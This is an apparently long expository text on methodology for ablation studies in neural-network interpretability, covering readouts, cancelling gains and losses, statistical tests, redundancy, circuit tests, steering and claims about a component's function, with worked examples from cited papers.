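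Two readouts can give opposite results for the same ablation on the same input. In the earlier example, the sentence should end in "Mary", and the logits are 3 for Mary, 0 for John, 2.7 for "the" and 2.3 for "a". Suppose an ablation raises Mary's logit to 3.5 and John's to 2, and leaves the other two unchanged. The log-probability of Mary rises from −0.83 to −0.68, so the ablation helped by that measure. Mary's margin over John falls from 3 to 1.5, so by that measure it did harm. The results differ because the two readouts compare Mary with different tokens.

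Effects can also cancel between token positions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed versions, most of which stored the weights at lower precision. On ordinary text, the compressed models' log-probabilities looked like those of the original models with symmetric noise added. Such noise can make the predictions for many single tokens better or worse without changing perplexity, which depends only on the average log-probability.

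### Equal losses and gains

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, report a case in which losses and gains cancelled exactly. They trained linear probes to read from a model's activations how deep a node lies in a tree and how far apart two nodes are. They then removed the few directions the probes used and had the model answer again. In one test, they asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 82 questions about the common ancestor of nodes in a tree.

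The intact model answered 33 of the 82 questions correctly (40.24 per cent). Removing the probes' subspace left 17 of those 33 answers correct (51.52 per cent) and made 16 of the 49 wrong answers correct (32.65 per cent). The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Condition | Correct | Lost, of 33 | Gained, of 49 | Lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 33 (40.24%) | – | – | – |
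| Probes' subspace removed | 33 (40.24%) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Random subspace removed | 35 (42.68%) | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Removing the probes' subspace changed the outcome on 39 per cent of the questions but had no effect on accuracy. Removing a random subspace changed the outcome on 24 per cent and raised accuracy slightly. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the net change was small because the ablation corrected some wrong answers while making some right ones wrong. They treat the result as exploratory.

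With only 82 questions, the standard error of the net change is about √32/82, or 6.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 13.5. The finding that accuracy did not change is therefore weak in itself.

The evidence for a larger disruption is also only suggestive. Both removals act on the same questions, so a test has to compare how many questions were lost under only one removal with how many were lost under only the other. The paper reports only totals, so these counts are unknown. If all 9 questions lost with the random subspace were also among the 16 lost with the other removal, the counts are 7 and 0, and an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.016. If the two groups did not overlap, the counts are 16 and 9, and p = 0.23. For losses and gains together, p could range from 0.0005 to about 0.13. The paper also describes only one random subspace,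 so these p-values don't account for the chance that another would have done more damage.

The counts don't show that the subspace helps with some kinds of question and hinders with others. Any ablation that changes outcomes can only lower accuracy on questions the intact model answers correctly and raise it on questions the intact model answers wrongly. To find a real difference between groups of questions, a researcher has to define the groups by something other than the model's answers, or use a readout such as the margin, which can rise or fall in both groups.

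### Net change and baseline accuracy

Let A be the intact model's accuracy, ℓ the share of its correct answers that the ablation loses, and g the share of its wrong answers that the ablation turns into correct ones. Then

net change in accuracy = (1 − A) g − A ℓ,

which is zero when A = g/(g + ℓ). Below that baseline the ablation raises accuracy, and above it the ablation lowers accuracy, even if ℓ and g stay the same. With the two rates from the common-ancestor questions, the net change in percentage points would be:

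| Baseline accuracy | Probes' subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +16.4 | +12.5 |
| 40.24% | 0 | +2.4 |
| 60% | −16.0 | −7.4 |
| 80% | −32.3 | −17.3 |

The contrast also changes sign, at a baseline of about 32 per cent. Removing the probes' subspace seems more helpful than removing a random one at a baseline of 20 per cent, and more harmful at 60 per cent.

Holding the rates fixed is realistic if the baseline changes because a researcher discards some of the questions the intact model got right, or some of those it got wrong. It is less realistic if the researcher switches to easier questions, because the model will answer those by wider margins and both rates will probably fall.

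Researchers often discard the questions that the intact model got wrong. A is then 1, the net change is −ℓ, and no ablation can appear to help. Dawes and colleagues did this with school maths problems from GSM8K. Removing the distance probe's subspace lost 5.49 per cent of the reasoning model's correct answers, compared with 2.75 per cent for a random subspace. The model had solved 91.0 per cent of 400 problems, so these are 20 and 10 problems out of 364. The result excludes the 36 problems the model had got wrong. If removing the probe's subspace rescued none of them, overall accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, and if it rescued all of them, accuracy rose by 4.

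For a chat model of the same size, the losses were 33.77 and 6.23 per cent. Accuracy must have fallen, because the ablation lost about 103 correct answers and the model had fewer than 100 wrong ones that could become correct. Flip rates that count changes in only one direction, such as those of Tiwari and colleagues, also don't show the net change.

### Questions close to the decision boundary

Noise can produce equal losses and gains, so these alone do not show that a component has two opposed functions. Dutta and colleagues found that most forms of compression changed accuracy by at most 2 points, while up to 13.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they ablated a model's last layers, accuracy barely changed at first, but the number of changed answers rose almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped.

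They had expected more losses than gains because, on a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer makes it correct only about one time in three. They attribute the result to models being less sure of their wrong answers. For Llama2-70B on the MMLU knowledge test, the most likely option led the next one by 0.758 in probability when the model was right and by 0.434 when it was wrong. Low precision therefore changed 5.0 per cent of the correct answers but 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If 40 per cent of the changed wrong answers became correct, g would be 5.3 per cent, and losses and gains would balance at a baseline of 51 per cent.

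With only two options, the balance needs no difference in confidence. Suppose that the margins of the correct answers are spread smoothly around zero with density f(0), and that an ablation adds a small change δ to each margin, unrelated to the margin's size. Then, approximately,

share gained − share lost = f(0) × mean of δ,

share gained + share lost = f(0) × mean of |δ|.

If f(0) is 0.1 and δ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the ablation turns 2 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right, whatever the baseline accuracy. The net change reflects the average δ, while the number of changed answers reflects the typical size of δ, regardless of sign.

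So the answers that change under ablation need to be compared with those that change when the control sets are ablated, with losses and gains compared separately. Some answers may change even with nothing ablated, because rounding can differ when the inputs are batched differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a decision model can shrink before its decisions change, reruns the unaltered model with other batch sizes and row orders and counts the changes as a noise floor. When a model samples its answers at random, the floor will be much higher, and repeated runs of the intact model can estimate it.

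Cancellation is also common outside ablation studies. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each with results for individual items. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

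### Classes of input that respond differently

Noise near the decision boundary should affect all kinds of input in roughly the same way. If losses concentrate in one recognisable class, the component probably does something for that class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked for such concentrated losses in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent.

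Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop. Some other classes improved slightly, with no evident connection to beds.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. Suppose that removing a unit randomly changed 4 per cent of the answers in each class, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images per class, so the net change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and the worst class would typically lose about 4 points. The drops for youth hostels and bedrooms are far larger, and so is the 50 per cent drop for waterfalls after the removal of a unit that responds to waterfalls. Chance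 would also not explain why the classes match what the units respond to.

Averaging accuracy over all classes affected which kind of unit seemed important. Ablating units that respond selectively to one class tended to reduce overall accuracy less than ablating unselective units, but to reduce accuracy more on the class it hurt most. Earlier researchers had measured only overall accuracy and concluded that selectivity was a poor guide to importance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also describes some units that matter for most classes, some that matter for particular classes and some that hardly matter at all.

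In language models, ablation can have large effects of opposite sign on two classes of input. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, showed Llama-3.1-8B five or ten worked examples and then had it sort strings into two classes. Half of the strings followed a pattern, such as XHXH for repetition or XBVBX for centre-embedding, and half were random. They removed the induction heads with the highest scores and measured recall, the share of each class that the model labelled correctly. The classes are the same size, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall. All figures below are in percentage points.

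| Task and number of examples | Heads removed | Pattern recall | Non-pattern recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-embedding, 5 | Induction, 3% | −57.7 | +42.9 | −7.4 |
| Centre-embedding, 5 | Random, 3% | +6.1 | −9.8 | −1.9 |
| Repetition, 10 | Induction, 1% | −2.5 | −44.4 | −23.5 |
| Repetition, 10 | Induction, 3% | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31.1 |
| Repetition, 10 | Random, 3% | −2.5 | −4.9 | −3.7 |

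On centre-embedding, accuracy fell by 7 points overall, but it fell by 58 points on one class and rose by 43 on the other. Removing random heads had much smaller effects, so these changes are unlikely to be ordinary noise. On repetition, removing 1 per cent of the heads mainly hurt the random strings, while removing 3 per cent hurt the patterned strings and helped the random ones. Whether ablation helps or hurts a class can therefore depend on how many components the researcher removes.

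Doan and colleagues ran the same test on repetition neurons, whose activity rises most when a text begins to repeat itself. Removing 250 of them from the last fifth of the layers lowered recall on patterned inputs by 38 to 68 points with ten examples, while recall on the other inputs tended to improve. Removing 250 from the middle layers lowered recall on patterned inputs by at most 7 points. They conclude that the late neurons bias the model towards finding repetition.

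A bias towards the non-pattern label would explain the opposite signs, because it would lower recall on patterned inputs and raise it on the others without any loss of the ability to detect patterns. The labels were the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar", and "Foo" always marks the patterned class in the example prompts, so the removed components might promote the word "Foo". Swapping the labels would test this, and an AUC computed from the model's scores for the two words would measure how well the ablated model still separates the classes. Some of the damage may be more general, because Doan and colleagues saw broken outputs after removing larger numbers of heads.

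### Components that favour one answer

A component that always pushes towards the same answer helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Ablating it will produce losses and gains on any test with a mixture of correct answers. With mean ablation, the average effect can vanish completely. Suppose that a neuron with activation a_i on input i changes the readout by w_i for each unit of activation. Replacing a_i with the mean ā then has the effect

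e_i = w_i (a_i − ā),

and if ā is the mean over the same inputs, the average of e_i is the covariance of w_i and a_i. Let the readout be the log-odds of "Yes" and let w be 0.5 on every input. With activations of 1 and 3, the effects are −0.5 and +0.5, and their average is zero. It would still be zero if w were 50.

The average effect reappears if the readout measures support for the correct answer. The weight w_i is then positive when "Yes" is right and negative when "No" is right. If the neuron is more active on inputs whose answer is "Yes", the covariance is positive and the ablation hurts performance on average. Unequal doses can also reverse effects, because the same replacement value may weaken a component's signal on one prompt and strengthen it on another.

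The influence w_i may also differ in sign because later parts of the network use the same signal differently. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found this in a study of how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. The study used 120 subjects, such as chess, with six yes/no questions about each. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, asked another about the same subject, and measured

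coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No".

A positive coupling means the model's second answer moves towards its first, and a negative coupling means it moves away. In Gemma-2-9B, 56 per cent of question pairs had a positive coupling, so an average over pairs would mix positive and negative effects.

Armstrong took the difference between the activations at an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No", averaged it over many questions, and removed the resulting direction from a range of layers. To measure what was left, the study fitted a line through the origin that predicts each pair's coupling after the ablation, κ′_i, from its coupling before, κ_i:

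share remaining = Σ κ_i κ′_i / Σ κ_i².

If two pairs have couplings of +2 and −2 and the ablation reduces them to +0.2 and −0.2, the average coupling is zero before and after, but the share remaining is 0.1. Because the share is calculated from squared couplings, it gives the most weight to strongly coupled pairs and describes weakly coupled ones less well. In the 19 models trained to follow instructions, removing the shared direction left at most 15 per cent of the coupling, while removing a random direction left between 75 and 106 per cent. The shared direction therefore carries nearly all of the influence, whether positive or negative.

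To test the direction's effect on each question, Armstrong added a fixed step along it and recorded whether the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question rose or fell. In three models without instruction training, they fell for 0, 0 and 21 per cent of the questions. In instruction-trained versions of the same models, they fell for 14, 49 and 43 per cent, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of one of them, for 96 per cent. The comparison covers only three matched pairs of models, and in some models the share varied widely between the groups of subjects tested.

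The instructions in the prompt can also reverse the sign. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed a positive coupling on 12 per cent of pairs when instructed to answer as a person taking a survey, and on 81 per cent when instructed to be a helpful assistant. Armstrong took the ten heads that carried the coupling under the survey prompt and, under the assistant prompt, replaced their outputs with those they produce after a first "Yes". This moved the second answers in the opposite direction to the coupling, by 70 per cent of its size. Pooling the two prompts could easily make these heads appear to have little influence.

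The same ablation illustrates that a benchmark average can miss changes in individual answers. In Qwen3-4B, a version that left the first token unchanged raised accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions by 1.3 points. But when Armstrong asked the model the study's own questions one at a time, with no earlier answer in the context, only 66 per cent of its answers stayed the same. Armstrong infers that the direction carries part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no.

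### Testing for opposite effects

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per input and one column per ablation, including a separate column for every control set. A researcher can use this table to compute the contrast on each input, then examine the distribution of contrasts as well as their mean.

For right and wrong answers, the standard test of the net change is McNemar's. It ignores the inputs whose outcome stayed the same and asks whether b losses and c gains could come from a fair coin:

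p = 2 × P(X ≥ max(b, c)), where X is binomial with b + c trials and probability ½,

with 1 as the upper limit. For the common-ancestor questions, b and c are both 16 and p is 1. This is the correct answer to the question of whether accuracy changed, but it gives no information about how many answers changed. Had the ablation lost one answer and gained one, p would also be 1.

To test for disruption, the researcher compares b, c and b + c with the same counts for each control set, and computes a p-value from the number of control sets whose counts are at least as large. The comparison must use individual control sets rather than their average. Suppose that each of 20 random sets helps on half of the inputs and harms the other half, but the inputs it helps differ from set to set. The average effect on each input is then close to zero, so the selected set will look like the only one with opposite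 effects.

Failing to find a change in accuracy is no proof that accuracy stayed the same. Singh recommends choosing in advance the largest difference m that one would still call negligible, and testing whether the true difference is smaller. If the two models disagree on a share d of the items and their true accuracies are equal, an 80 per cent chance of passing this test at the usual 5 per cent level requires about

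n = 8.56 d / m²

items. Singh's own formula has 6.18 in place of 8.56, which gives a chance of only about 60 per cent, because the observed difference has to stay clear of both +m and −m. The ablation of the probes' subspace had d = 0.39. Showing that it left accuracy unchanged to within 5 points would take about 1,300 questions, and to within 2 points about 8,400.

For an interval around the mean contrast, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. It should resample both inputs and control sets, because the error has two sources:

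(standard error)² ≈ σ_x²/N + σ_c²/K,

where σ_x is the spread of the contrast over N inputs and σ_c the spread of the average effect over K control sets. With σ_x = 1 nat, N = 1,000, σ_c = 0.2 nats and K = 5, the two sources contribute errors of 0.03 and 0.09 nats. Resampling only the inputs would make the interval about a third of its proper width. A single control set gives no estimate of σ_c at all.

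Resampling has to keep related inputs together. Each of Armstrong's subjects appears in 30 question pairs, so the study resamples whole subjects. Treating the pairs as independent would overstate the amount of evidence.

Subgroups are convincing only if the researcher fixes them before seeing the effects, because sorting inputs by whether the ablation helped or harmed them will always produce two groups with opposite effects. Doan and colleagues had a reason to separate patterned from random strings in advance. They expected the heads to support patterned strings and, wrongly, to have little influence on random ones.

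The researcher should then test the difference between the subgroups. Suppose the contrast is 3 points in one group and 1 point in the other, each with a standard error of 1.4. The first is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.5), but this doesn't show that the component matters only for the first group. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 2, so the data are compatible with equal effects in both. If a researcher finds a promising subgroup only after the experiment, running the same test on new inputs can show whether the difference is real.

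## What a pattern of results shows about a component's function

When accuracy falls after an ablation, a researcher might conclude that the component affects the task, that the task depends on it, or that it performs a particular step of the task, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why a drop in performance is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The component affects the output | An effect on new inputs that exceeds the noise and does not come from the replacement value | The inserted value may do the harm |
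| It does so more than comparable components | A larger effect than that of matched control sets | Removing any components from the same layers might do as much harm |
| It does so for this task in particular | A larger gap between target and off-target effects than control sets produce | The target task may be easier to disrupt |
| The task needs it | The model can no longer do the task once the component is gone | The model may do the task less well but still do it |
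| It performs a named computation | Changing what the component represents changes the answer as that computation predicts, in new contexts too | Removing a component that did something else could cause the same drop |

A component can meet a later condition in this table without meeting an earlier one. The model may need its first layer for every task, which makes the layer necessary but not specific to any of them. Removing a set of heads might instead lower accuracy on one task from 90 to 85 per cent, with no drop on other tasks or when control sets are removed. Those heads are specific to the task, but the model can mostly do it without them.

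### Harm from the replacement and benefit from the original

A drop in performance can mean that the original content helped or that its replacement did harm. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often published studies confuse the two. It deals with content removed from a model's input, not components inside the network. The models make predictions from tables and also receive information about what the columns mean. To test whether this information helps, researchers often shuffle the column names and measure the drop in performance.

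If Q is performance, two different quantities are at stake:

content sensitivity = Q(right content) − Q(altered content),

predictive utility = Q(right content) − Q(content absent, all else equal).

On the Credit-g dataset, shuffling the names lowered the AUC by 0.066, but masking them raised it by 0.003. The model did no better with the right names than with none, so the drop from shuffling was due entirely to the wrong names.

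Sheem and colleagues then audited 25 ablation comparisons from nine studies. Eighteen of these came with an explicit claim that the content improved prediction, but only one had a control that clearly removed the content and left the rest of the input, the model and the training unchanged. Eleven had controls that failed at least one of these conditions, and the published descriptions of the other six were too incomplete to judge. The content may still have been useful in all 18 cases. The audit also doesn't measure how common the mistake is in ablations of internal components, although resample ablation carries the same risk.

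### Xu's five outcomes

Xu sorts the results of ablating heads selected by their attention patterns into five categories.

| Outcome | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect of any selection tested on that model and task, and at least 3 times that of matched random sets | Name-mover heads in OLMoE, indirect-object task |
| Secondary cause | An effect of typically 10 points or more and at least 3 times that of random sets, but another selection has a larger one | S-Inhibition heads in Pythia, indirect-object task |
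| Correlate | The heads attend as expected, but removing them does little or no harm because the answer is already in the residual stream | Name-mover heads in Pythia, indirect-object task |
| Interferer | Removing the heads improves performance, both together and one at a time | Heads selected for variable binding in Pythia |
| Null | An effect within about one standard deviation of the random average, and at most twice its size | S-Inhibition heads in OLMoE, indirect-object task |

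Whether a component counts as a primary or secondary cause depends on what else the researcher tested. Pythia's S-Inhibition heads count as a secondary cause only because Xu also removed the heads that attend to the previous word, and this lowered accuracy by 82 points. Without that comparison, the S-Inhibition heads would have counted as the primary cause.

Xu does not always apply the thresholds consistently. Xu lists OLMo's name-mover heads as a secondary cause, although their effect meets the criteria for a null: it was 1.8 times the random average and less than one standard deviation above it. Removing OLMoE's previous-word heads raised accuracy on the indirect-object task by 26 points, a larger change than the 18-point loss from removing the model's primary cause. Xu classifies this result as a null because no single head produced the gain.

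A component's label can also depend on the readout. OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads give a null result when the readout is accuracy, but Xu calls them a "margin-only secondary" cause because they affect the logit difference.

The only clear case of interference comes from the variable-binding task about people and their cities. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent, while removing random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. The margin between the two cities also rose, from 0.39 to about 1.4, so the gain did not come only from other words becoming less likely. Four of the five heads mainly attend to the first token of the text, and Xu suggests that the output this produces interferes with the answer. When Xu excluded such heads and selected five others, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

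The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where removing the original five heads lowered accuracy by 26.6 points and removing the filtered set lowered it by only 0.8. Xu therefore recommends ablating each selected head separately and says that a group's effect is roughly the sum of the individual effects. That isn't true of Pythia's five interfering heads. Removing any one of them raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, which adds up to at least 65, but removing all five raised it by 37.4. Ablating heads one at a time can identify which of them help and which interfere, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them together.

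### Why redundancy defeats tests of necessity

Removing one component at a time fails as a test of necessity when a network can reach the answer by either of two routes, A and B.

| Routes left intact | Answer if either route is enough | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Right | Right |
| A only | Right | Wrong |
| B only | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong |

If either component A or component B is enough to produce a behavior, removing only one of them changes nothing. A researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, although the network fails when both are removed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination, to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so asking what would have happened without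 one of them never identifies a cause.

In a related case, called preemption, one cause prevents the other from acting, as when an active head keeps a backup head inactive. Mueller argues that ordinary ablation will find the active head but miss the backup. However, if the backup fully makes up for the loss of the active head, ablation will miss both.

The readout can make components look more redundant than they are. Suppose that A and B each add 4 to the margin between two possible answers, and that the margin is zero without them. The right answer then has a probability of 0.9997 with both, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one component lowers the probability by about 0.02 and removing both lowers it by about 0.5, which looks like redundancy. But each removal lowers the margin by 4, so the two effects add up on that measure.

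Testing every combination would reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests searching step by step, and also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in a network that lacks both brings the answer back. A successful restoration shows that the route can produce the answer, but not that the intact network uses it.

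Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components affect the same output, their effects usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. The evidence for backup behaviour is stronger, although researchers disagree about its mechanism.

### Testing a whole circuit

If single removals can miss a redundant function, researchers can remove the whole set of components they think performs it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests for such sets and applies them to two circuits that researchers built into small transformers and four that they found in trained ones. These circuits consist of connections between components, and removing a connection means replacing the signal it carries.

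One test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing each of 100 random circuits of the same size. The circuit passes if the probability that removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit is significantly above 90 per cent, at the 5 per cent level. This requires removing it to do more damage than removing at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model, but the circuit for completing Python documentation failed when the random circuits came from the whole model. Random circuits drawn from the whole model can overlap with the discovered circuit, so drawing them only from the rest of the model is a better test of whether the discovered circuit matters more than the rest.

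A stricter test checks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If it does, the model's score on each input after the circuit is removed should be unrelated to its original score. Of the four circuits, only the one for continuing repeated sequences passed. The indirect-object circuit failed, so the rest of GPT-2 small still carries information about the task, even though removing the circuit does more damage than removing random circuits. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no relation between the scores, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss a real one.

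A circuit can also contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either a worse approximation of the model. So an effect of the whole set is not evidence that each member contributes.

For the same two circuits, replacing every signal in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from a similar prompt with a few words changed, but not when they were zeros. One possible reason is that replacing only some signals mixes two prompts, while replacing all of them amounts to running the model on the other prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

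### Sign errors that survive ablation or steering

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) report a larger test of joint removal and a test of control in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They gave five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters problems on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, and collected solutions in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign. They replayed each solution up to that sign and measured the sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the opposite sign.

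For each model, they used an earlier batch of cases to choose late MLP layers that seemed to write the sign. On new cases, they removed the part of these layers' output along a single direction that separates minus from plus. They compared the result with the same removal in 40 random sets of five layers. In a separate steering experiment, they subtracted the direction with increasing strength and counted how many wrongly written minus signs changed to plus.

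| Model and task | Change in lead, strongest single layer | Change in lead, selected layers together | Change in lead, random sets: average (range) | Minus signs changed by the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, integrals | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 (−0.96 to 0.69) | 81% |
| Llama, determinants | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 (−1.42 to 0.16) | 35% |
| Qwen, determinants | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 (−1.47 to 0.17) | 28% |
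| Mistral, integrals | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 (−0.24 to 0.21) | 76% |
| Phi, determinants | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 (−4.47 to −1.27) | 3% |

In Qwen, ablating any single layer has little effect, but ablating the selected layers together does more damage than ablating any of the 40 random sets (p = 1/41, or 0.024). This would be expected if several layers write the same signal. The random sets match the selected set only in the number of layers, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of depth. Random layers may also write little along the chosen direction, so ablating them would remove little.

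The result was reversed in Phi, where random sets did about 14 times as much damage as the selected layers. Yet the sign seemed at least as easy to locate in Phi as in the other models, since the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97 per cent of determinant errors. Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi's resistance to redundant writing across about 15 layers and to very large leads, with a median of 17.8 logits. Redundancy among those layers can't be the whole explanation, because removing the contributions of the top 15 together lowered the lead by only 1.34. A stronger intervention that also disabled some attention heads lowered it by 6.70, so attention probably plays a part, but this still didn't change any signs.

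The Mistral results show that steering can work where ablation has almost no effect. Ablating the selected layers affected integrals more than ablating any of the 40 random sets, but only slightly, while steering changed three quarters of the wrong minus signs. A random direction of the same strength changed only 1 of 923 signs across the whole experiment, so the success depends on the direction. But steering can push the network much harder than its own layers do, so its success is evidence that the direction can control the sign, not that the model needs those layers to write it.

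In Llama, steering correct answers made 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants wrong, but none of the 72 correct plus signs. This showed that the direction represents "minus", whether or not a minus is correct. A researcher who had steered only the errors might have concluded that the direction caused the mistakes.

### Evidence for a named computation

Claiming that a component performs a specific computation, such as addition, requires evidence about what its output represents. Quirke (2026) tested such claims in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. If a head's output represents an instruction to add, moving that output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

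Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The selected heads first had to pass three easier tests:

- Removing them harmed one kind of problem more than the others. Quirke calls this necessity, although it requires only damage and not failure.
- A probe could read the kind of problem or the requested operation from their outputs.
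- Restoring a head's original output in the same prompt repaired the damage.

In Qwen, removing the five heads selected for clock-time problems reduced performance by 1.875 nats on those problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the output of the most important head while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. This was 0.129 nats less than the 1.338-nat rise produced by an output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target prompt, so the head carried something general about the source prompt and not the instruction to add.

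None of the heads Quirke put through the transfer test passed it cleanly. The full test, with matched controls, covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

To check that the method could detect a transferable state, Quirke inserted a known task vector into Qwen. Success on a comparison task rose from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. The main tests also used prompts with a competing instruction, which may have been strong enough to cause some of their failures. A head could also contribute to addition in a way that depends on other heads' activity in the same prompt. Quirke's results are therefore evidence against the claim that these heads carry a portable instruction, but not against the claim that they help the model add.

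Even a successful transfer may be consistent with several computations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, affects many methods for explaining networks. For example, a component might add two numbers or retrieve a memorised sum. Removing it would do the same harm in both cases, and researchers could distinguish them only by testing the model on sums it has never seen.

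Méloux and colleagues also recommend repeating an analysis on the same network with random weights. They showed that a probe on an untrained language model could classify the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. They consider this comparison a very weak test, since outperforming a random network doesn't rule out other computations in the trained one.

### Reading the results together

Several explanations usually fit a single pattern of results, and further experiments can separate some of them.

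| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | Experiments that help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Larger effect than random sets, but not than matched sets | The layer or level of activity causes the harm; the controls share the function; activity is how the components work; there are too few control sets | Ablate the same controls on other tasks; draw more sets |
| Effect on a probe or a later component, but not on the output | Later layers don't use the information; they make up for its loss; the output measure is at its limit | Train a new probe; hold later components at their normal outputs; measure the margin |
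| Effect on the output without a direct effect | The component acts through later components or normalisation; the replacement disrupts later layers | Freeze each path in turn; try another replacement |
| Direct effect, but little change in the output after ablation | Later components compensate; they already opposed the component in the intact network | Measure their contributions before and after; vary the ablation's strength |
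| Average effect of zero, with lost and gained items | Answers near the decision boundary change at random; the component favours one answer; it affects classes of input differently | Count changes under each control set; swap the answer labels; test classes chosen in advance |
| No effect from either of two sets, but a large effect from both | The sets are redundant; removing more components does more general damage | Remove random sets of the combined size |

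Agarwal and colleagues found direct effects that were larger than the effects of removing the components, and others that were smaller. One attention head in Phi had a direct effect of 2.89 logits on determinant errors, more than any of the model's MLP layers. Removing it lowered the sign's lead by 0.46 logits in one run and had almost no effect when they repeated the experiment. In Gemma, the late heads had direct effects close to zero, but removing several of them together lowered the lead on new integration problems by 0.80 logits. These heads seem to act through later MLP layers.

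Ablating a component can change a later component without changing the output, even if the output depends on the later component. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and the hiker survived by ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen.

Components with no measurable effect on the output can still help explain how a network arrives at an intermediate result. In Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a feature that promotes the next item in a series, but their output-based analysis did not show how the network computes it. Mueller used the feature's own activation as the readout and found a chain of earlier features leading to it, which detect first individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, and finally increasing sequences. Mueller also found features for numbered citations, which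 probably reflect the texts used rather than the general ability to continue a series, and recommends more varied texts to filter out such features.
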